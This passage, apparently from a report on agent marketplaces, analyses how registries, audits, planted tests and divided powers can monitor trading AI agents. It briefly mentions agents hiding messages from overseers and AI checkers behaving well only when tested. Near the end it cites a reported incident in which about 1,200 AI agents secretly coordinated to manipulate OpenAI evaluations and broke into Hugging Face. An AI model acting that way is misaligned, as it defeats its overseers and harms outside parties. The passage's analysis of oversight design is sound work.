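4. If the complaint is justified, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal and reports it to future partners who ask.

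Merchants deal honestly only if both have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment. With the payoffs of the data swap, honest merchants therefore earn 1 − Q per deal, where Q is the price of a query. Let J be the damages and C the cost of an appeal. If a cheat loses exactly what it pays in damages, the system works when

δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of 1 and C.

Damages have to be at least 1 to cancel the gain from cheating, and at least C to make an appeal worthwhile. They can't exceed the value of all future trade, or the cheat would refuse to pay and leave the market. If a query costs 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, future trade is worth about 89, so the judge can choose from a wide range of damages. The system can work only if the discount factor is at least about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for two permanent partners who see each other's conduct exactly.

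The rules give each merchant a reason to do things that benefit everyone but cost him something. A merchant who skips the query saves 0.1, but he loses the right to appeal and his partner will cheat him. A victim gives evidence because he receives damages, and a cheat pays those damages to protect his future trade. The law merchant's rules therefore largely remove the reason agents had, in the earlier discussion of sanctions, to leave punishment to others.

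The judge needs to keep only a list of unpaid judgments. He doesn't observe the deals or keep a history of each merchant. If everyone follows the rules, the list is empty, but merchants still pay for every query. In the example, those fees take up a tenth of the value of honest trade.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who demands a bribe and threatens to report a nonexistent unpaid judgment. In the equilibrium they describe, merchants refuse because they expect a judge who has received one bribe to demand another. The judge has a reason not to ask, because he lives on fees and loses them when merchants stop using his services. This outcome depends heavily on what the merchants expect. If they all expect a small demand with every deal and a false report whenever they refuse, paying may be cheaper.

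The history behind the model is also in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs don't show that trade can thrive without public force. The model still shows that a system of private judges could work if merchants can't change their names and the judge can tell who cheated.

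Both conditions are harder to meet for software agents, but queries should be cheap. If a query costs a hundredth of a cent, it adds about 0.1% to a payment of nine cents, the average for the agent payments Ramji and colleagues studied. A million agents that pair up once a second would send a million queries a second, which a registry could divide among many servers. Agents could also reuse a clean answer for a minute when they deal with the same partner again, but they might then take up to a minute to learn that the partner had refused to pay damages.

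### What one organisation cannot see

When agents from two companies trade, the marketplace or the model provider may have a fuller log than either company. But none of them necessarily sees what the agents did elsewhere.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The first two columns below give their descriptions, and the third applies the results above.

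| Setting | Who governs the agents | Monitoring that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Its own complete logs |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules | Audits or a shared record that the rules require |
| Open environments | No central authority governs the agents | Public registries that agents choose to consult |

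A company that moves its agents from the first setting to the second may keep all of its logs and still lose sight of most of what matters. Suppose that 2% of an honest seller's files are faulty by accident, while a cheat deliberately makes 10% of its files worthless. A company that buys ten files has an 18% chance of getting at least one bad file from the honest seller and a 65% chance from the cheat, so finding one is only weak evidence of cheating. If 1,000 companies each buy ten files and pool their results, they can expect about 200 bad files from the honest seller and about 1,000 from the cheat, which is enough to tell the two apart clearly.

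Reid and colleagues also list failures that would be hard to detect even with complete logs. Agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or develop ways of communicating that people can't follow. Human overseers might have more to review than they can handle. The report offers a framework for thinking about such risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Alternatives to a single observer

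The companies in this example can produce the total they need without giving anybody their full records. Each could publish its counts of good and bad files, or they could use cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum. Rivals might still submit false counts, so the companies would need a way to check some of those counts.

Random audits could provide that check without a complete central log:

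1. After each deal, both sides sign the record and publish a short digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the content, but it exposes any later change.
2. A random draw that no participant controls selects a few deals.
3. Both sides give an auditor the full records of those deals, and the rules treat a refusal as a failed audit.
4. The auditor publishes the result and deletes the records.

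Different auditors could check different deals, so none would see more than a small part of the market. Because each side holds a signed copy, neither can erase a deal alone, which addresses the problem Pei identifies. The scheme works much less well against collusion, because two agents that secretly fix prices both have a reason to leave their agreement out of the records, and auditors can only select recorded deals.

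Automated monitors can keep up with agents that trade thousands of times a second, and each marketplace can run its own. They are most useful for faults that a program can recognise immediately, such as a missing payment. Running many copies of one monitor on the same deals adds little information, since every copy will miss the same faults. Monitors with different designs would be better, even if each were slightly less accurate.

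A shared ledger gives all participants the same record, which is hard for any one of them to alter. But the ERC-8004 registries described earlier show that a tamper-proof ledger can still fill with unverified reviews. Publishing every deal would also expose the participants' business, but if the ledger showed only noisy averages across a large market, participants would lose most of their incentive to behave well.

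A registry modelled on the law merchant would disclose much less, because a query would reveal only whether an agent had an unpaid judgment. Companies could choose among several judges, as long as all the judges reported to the same registry. The registry wouldn't help in the example of the faulty files, however, because a buyer with one bad file out of ten can't prove that the seller cheated. Only pooled results from many buyers can show that, so the registry would also have to accept complaints based on them.

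## The power a central monitor gains, and ways to limit it

A central monitor is a single party that collects information on many agents' conduct and that others rely on. This role gives it the power to mislead those who rely on it. For example, a registry that can warn a million buyers about a cheat can also falsely warn them about an honest seller.

### How monitoring becomes power

The power to exclude is the easiest to measure. In the law-merchant example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a trader's future business was worth about 89 times what it could gain from one defection. The fear of losing that business deters cheating, but a monitor that can take it away could also demand almost as much in fees or favours. If the trader could earn 80% as much in another market, it would lose only about 18 times the gain from defecting if excluded. That is still enough to deter cheating, so access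 to another market can remove most of the monitor's leverage without removing the deterrent.

Knowing everyone's dealings is valuable to a monitor even if it never excludes anybody. Suppose a seller would accept 4 cents for a data set and a buyer would pay up to 10. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on about 7. A monitor that has read the buyer's last thousand deals can estimate the 10-cent limit, and if it also runs agents that sell data, they can ask for 9.9. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They suggest that better agents and better information may be worth more in agent markets than in human ones, because agents negotiate much more often.

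A monitor also decides what counts as defection. For example, it might flag every response that takes longer than 200 milliseconds. If its own agents run in the same data centre as the marketplace, they will hardly ever be late. A rival whose responses are late 3% of the time would get about 30 flags in 1,000 deals, three times the limit in the exclusion rule discussed earlier. The monitor would then exclude that rival, even though the rule looks neutral and may be applied accurately.

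Biased enforcement is harder to spot than a biased rule. If the monitor wrongly flags 1.2% of its rivals' deals and 0.8% of its own agents' deals, each rival sees only its own error rate and can't compare it with the rate for the monitor's agents.

### Why there may be only a few monitors

Reputation deters defection in the data swap only if more than half of all partners know an agent's record. If two registries of equal size keep separate records and every buyer consults only one, just half the market knows about a cheat listed in one of them, which is too few. A registry that covers 80% of buyers exceeds the threshold. This gives both buyers and sellers a reason to join the larger registry, which makes it larger still.

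This effect is weaker for goods that cost little to produce relative to their value, because fewer partners then need to know the record, so several registries could each be big enough. Programs can also query two registries almost as easily as one. If a few monitors come to dominate, the reason may therefore have more to do with producing records than with looking them up. A good checking system costs about the same to build whether it serves a thousand agents or a million, and the company that runs a busy marketplace already has the logs.

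A single large provider isn't best for every task, however. In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues studied policing in American metropolitan areas, and their results contradicted the theory behind proposals for sweeping reform. Areas with a mix of large and small providers could gain economies of scale in some services and avoid the disadvantages of size in others. By analogy, a market might benefit from one shared list of unpaid judgments but many small, specialised checkers to assess the quality of medical or financial data.

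Private companies will probably run much of this infrastructure. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that regulators alone can't create the means of identifying and tracking agents, and it expects the private sector to play a substantial role. The services that agents use in 2026 already differ in who controls them. Anyone can read the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, but on a platform with a single operator, that operator decides what outsiders can see. Such platforms can grow quickly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted more than 770,000 registered agents, although only about 90,700 were active during the three weeks counted.

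Speed makes people less likely to notice when a monitor goes wrong. Suppose a million agents each attempt one deal a second, and a new rule wrongly blocks 1% of those deals. If someone notices after an hour, the rule has already blocked 36 million. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, observe that dealings which used to be visible, deliberate and reversible become continuous, opaque and harder to audit when agents take over. They expect users to be reluctant to delegate important tasks to systems whose decisions they can't contest. That gives monitors a commercial reason to be fair, but a weak one if users have no alternative.

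### When severe harm may justify broad monitoring

The case for a powerful central monitor is strongest when the harm would be irreparable. Penalties work only on agents and principals that have something to lose. If one order in ten million would give someone the means to cause a deadly epidemic, and the buyer doesn't care about punishment, the monitor has to stop that order before delivery. Auditing a random 1% of orders would miss it 99% of the time, so the monitor would have to check every order that might be dangerous. A system built only after a disaster could also come too late.

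Even if the argument for central monitoring is sound, such monitoring carries serious risks. A system that can detect and stop almost anything could help a despotic government suppress opposition, and people who know they are being recorded may avoid unpopular opinions. If the wrong people took control of the system, there might be no rival institution left to correct them.

It also applies to only some kinds of harm. When damage builds up slowly, as with most pollution, an enforcer can identify those responsible afterwards and tolerate missing a few. The same is true of worthless data sets. A market could therefore check every order for dangerous biological material and rely on random audits for ordinary goods. Restricting the monitor to that purpose is the hard part, because a program that reads every order to find the dangerous ones also collects information about the rest.

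### Keeping the monitor honest

A monitor may also fail to do its job. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night. Only Bob knows whether he has checked. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without checking. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to check.

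In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

A market could test a program that checks data sets in the same way. Let the cost of one careful check be 1.

1. An outside body secretly asks sellers to send worthless filler in one deal out of ten and real data in the others.
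2. The checker earns 10 for identifying planted filler, 1.11 for correctly passing real data, and nothing for a wrong answer.
3. If it checks every file, it earns 2 per deal on average. After the cost of checking, it keeps 1.
4. If it checks nothing and always reports real data, it earns 1.11 in nine deals out of ten, which also averages 1. Always reporting filler earns 10 in one deal out of ten, again an average of 1.

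Checkers no longer gain by being lazy, and slightly higher rewards make careful checking strictly better. If the body plants filler in only one deal in 1,000, the reward for finding it has to rise to 1,000, although the average payment per deal is still 2. A market that can't promise such large rewards has to plant violations more often.

Planted violations are already common. Rahman mentions that airport security staff in the United States see images of bombs superimposed on their screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small online tasks, workers assess some images whose quality is already known.

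Fast markets make these tests more informative. If one file in 1,000 is planted and a checker makes 100 checks a second, it faces a test every ten seconds. A checker that misses a fifth of the planted files will fail about 20 tests in 17 minutes. But the planted files have to look like real cheating, since a capable AI checker may learn to recognise tests and be careful only during them.

Each planted file also wastes a deal. Rahman points out that the worker could avoid such a loss by doing something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. A seller could similarly hide a harmless mark in a good file for the checker to find. Finding the mark would show that the checker had opened the file, but not that it had judged the data's quality.

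The scheme fails if the seller tells the checker which files are planted. Rahman accepts this weakness, but notes that adding another worker can allow for payments that resist collusion. The checker also can't give the secret instructions, because it would then know which files are planted. A marketplace that runs its own checker therefore needs someone else to plant the violations, and that party also needs to be monitored.

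Adding more monitors doesn't necessarily limit a central monitor's power. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before it and can hide what it finds in return for a bribe. A monitor that faces a $100 fine would pay up to $100 for silence, so the reward for exposing it must be at least $100.

That reward tempts the investigator to accuse someone without investigating. If the next monitor would expose a false accusation 80% of the time, the fine for making one must be at least $125. The reward for exposing it must then also be at least $125, which requires a fine of about $156 at the following link. Twenty links along, the reward is about $8,700. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully in an equilibrium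 without bribery.

The proof assumes that no monitor has ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal. It therefore supports ending the chain with people who would refuse a bribe, or with a group too large to bribe, possibly the monitor's own users.

### Users acting together

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem in foreign trading cities, where a ruler strong enough to protect them was also strong enough to rob them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds solved this by making the ruler's promise of safety credible. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later account of the theory, merchants needed an organisation because, when a city had a lot of trade, any one merchant's future taxes were worth less to the ruler than the goods the ruler could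 seize.

The same arithmetic applies to a marketplace that holds deposits. Suppose it has 100,000 agents, earns a cent a day from each, and has a discount factor of 0.99 per day. One agent's future fees are then worth 99 cents to the marketplace. If it can invent an offence and keep the agent's $75 deposit, the threat of losing that agent won't deter it. At least 76 agents would have to leave together for the marketplace to lose more than it gains.

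Even if everyone left, the marketplace would lose only $99,000 in future fees, which equals 1,320 deposits, so it would profit from seizing more than that. Joint action can protect users against selective abuse, but not against a monitor that robs a large share of them at once. A market can remove this incentive by putting deposits where the monitor can't take them for itself.

Boycotts are also hard to sustain. A ruler who has lost most of his trade has good reason to offer favourable terms to any merchant who returns, and to honour them. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* uses the history of German merchants in Bruges to show how important it was to stop merchants from accepting such offers.

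| Embargo | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1280–1282 | Most foreign merchants moved to the nearby town of Aardenburg | Bruges made a new agreement, but kept ignoring the rights of the Germans, who could not bind their own members |
| 1307–1309 | The Germans alone, whose towns could now expel those who broke ranks | Bruges respected the agreement, and trade grew for about fifty years |
| 1358–1360 | The Hansa, a league of German towns, which threatened to exclude violators for good | Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in |

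Historians and economists disagree about how typical this was. Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue that most guilds were local bodies that bought monopolies from their own rulers. Large trading centres often had half a dozen rival guilds, so a joint boycott was unlikely if the ruler mistreated only one of them. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, find that guilds could have supported efficient trade without punishing members who broke an embargo, if they could restrict membership.

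All of these accounts give guilds some power to keep people out. An association of users strong enough to discipline a monitor might also exclude newcomers or fix prices. A market would have to let new users join the association on equal terms, although this could make the association's boycotts harder to enforce.

Leaving is easier for software agents, which can share information about a monitor's decisions within seconds and, if another marketplace exists, move there at an agreed signal. But principals should decide when agents leave, because agents that can unite against an abusive monitor can apparently also unite against a legitimate one. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000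 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluations. About 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation system worked.

### Dividing the monitor's powers

Ruan proposes separating three functions that a single monitor might otherwise combine. One branch sets the rules and limits of a task, another carries out the task inside protected hardware, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it. A separate judicial body hears disputes. A monitor that wrote the 200-millisecond rule would therefore not decide whether a rival had broken it.

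The separation helps only if the branches are independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and abusing an honest agent requires both the rule-maker and the judge to cooperate. The chance of abuse is one in 10,000 if their corruption is independent, but may be close to one in 100 if the same company appoints both. Checking each result before release also takes time. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that must finish one deal before starting the next can make at most 20 deals a second.

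Ruan's working paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Its detailed case study, on international financial settlement, illustrates the design but doesn't test it. The design also depends on a blockchain and token from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. The proposal includes a tax meant to prevent monopolies, but separate branches could still depend on whoever controls the shared platform.

Törnberg would also separate functions and make authority depend on performance. In a scientific journal run by AI agents, for example, editors would have to record their reasons for each decision and would keep their positions only if their decisions held up. Törnberg warns that promoting those with the best past results can itself concentrate power, and that evaluators may start to optimise for whatever scores well on the measure.

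Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues for a more radical view, that no authority should be in charge at all. Many parties with different goals can keep one another in check under a few simple rules, much as the US Constitution set institutions against each other. In this view, the friction is worthwhile because avoiding tyranny matters more than efficiency. As long as every party is small, each benefits from preserving a framework that gives it access to the others' services.

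The weakness of the voluntary approach is that it assumes every party is small, and a registry used by 80% of buyers is not. Voluntary rules also can't stop a party from leaving. This is tolerable when the worst outcome is a bad data set, so the approach suits ordinary trade much better than orders for dangerous materials.

### What each limit costs and what power it leaves

Random audits can reveal biased enforcement if the auditor sees decisions about many agents. To distinguish the flag rates of 1.2% and 0.8% reliably, an auditor would need about 20,000 deals from each group. The difference might not be due to bias, so people would also have to re-examine the roughly 400 flagged deals. At ten minutes each, that takes 67 hours, which is manageable for a large marketplace. But this audit only tests whether the monitor applied its rule equally, so it would not reveal a problem with the 200-millisecond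 rule itself. The monitor would also keep its power over the rules and over any dealings it leaves out of the log.

Using several competing monitors weakens each one's power to exclude. Suppose five monitors check each deal and a penalty requires three of them to agree, so no single monitor can ban a rival. If each catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest deals, and their errors are independent, the majority catches 99% of cheats and wrongly penalises about one honest deal in 100 million. However, each deal needs five checks instead of one, and the monitors need different owners as well as different designs.

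Competition among monitors works less well when sellers choose their own, because they may prefer the most lenient one. This could lower standards, as inflated ratings do on human platforms. Letting buyers choose avoids the problem, but an honest seller may then have to satisfy several sets of rules.

Portable records make it easier to leave a monitor. Without them, an agent that moves has to start again as a distrusted newcomer, so even a bad monitor can keep its users. If both parties sign each entry, as in the audit scheme described earlier, other monitors can verify it. The agent might leave out its failures, but if both parties also sign a running number for each deal, any missing entries will leave visible gaps. Sharing the record gives up some privacy, since it reveals whom the agent has dealt with. The new monitor still decides how much weight to give the old entries.

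An agent can use a cryptographic proof to show that it has followed a rule without revealing its dealings. For example, it could prove that it spent less than $10 today without disclosing what it bought or from whom. The Foresight Institute describes a similar arrangement for AI developers, who would test their models locally and share only the results with evaluators. The evaluators could confirm that a model meets an agreed standard without learning how it works. Such proofs need not undermine cooperation in the way Pai and colleagues describe, because they still expose any agent that breaks the rule.

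The main drawback is the computing required. The Foresight Institute considers large-scale use of such methods prohibitively expensive for now and expects them to begin in specialised niches. If one proof takes a second, an agent that makes 100 deals a second can't prove each deal separately on one machine. It could produce one proof each minute covering that minute's 6,000 deals, but the delay would allow the $60 burst of cheating described earlier. A proof also only shows that the data in the log satisfy the rule. Someone still has to write the rule and make sure the log is complete.

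Appeals let an agent challenge both the facts and the rule. Törnberg recommends appeals to independent bodies, since a reviewer who shares the original judge's biases will repeat its mistakes. But a monitor can badly hurt a rival even if the rival's appeal succeeds, because the rival loses income while it is banned. If the rival makes 100 deals a second and earns a tenth of a cent on each, a one-day ban costs it $8,640.

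The market could let the banned agent keep trading at a reduced rate until the appeal is over, or make the monitor pay compensation if it loses the appeal. If the monitor gains $8,640 a day from the ban and appeals overturn only half of such bans, the compensation has to exceed $17,280 per day of the ban to make them unprofitable. But if the monitor also has to pay that much for honest mistakes, it may become reluctant to ban real cheats.

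Even a decentralised ledger can depend on a few operators. Someone has to put new entries in order, maintain the software and run the search services that most agents use to read the ledger. A company that dominates any of these tasks could delay or hide an entry without changing it.

A party that decides whose reviews count gains similar power. Few agents using ERC-8004 will assess thousands of reviewers themselves, so most would probably rely on somebody else's list. On Base, excluding the reviewers that Xiong and colleagues flagged left most rated agents with no feedback. Whoever publishes the list that most agents use could therefore decide which sellers have any reputation, even without controlling the ledger.
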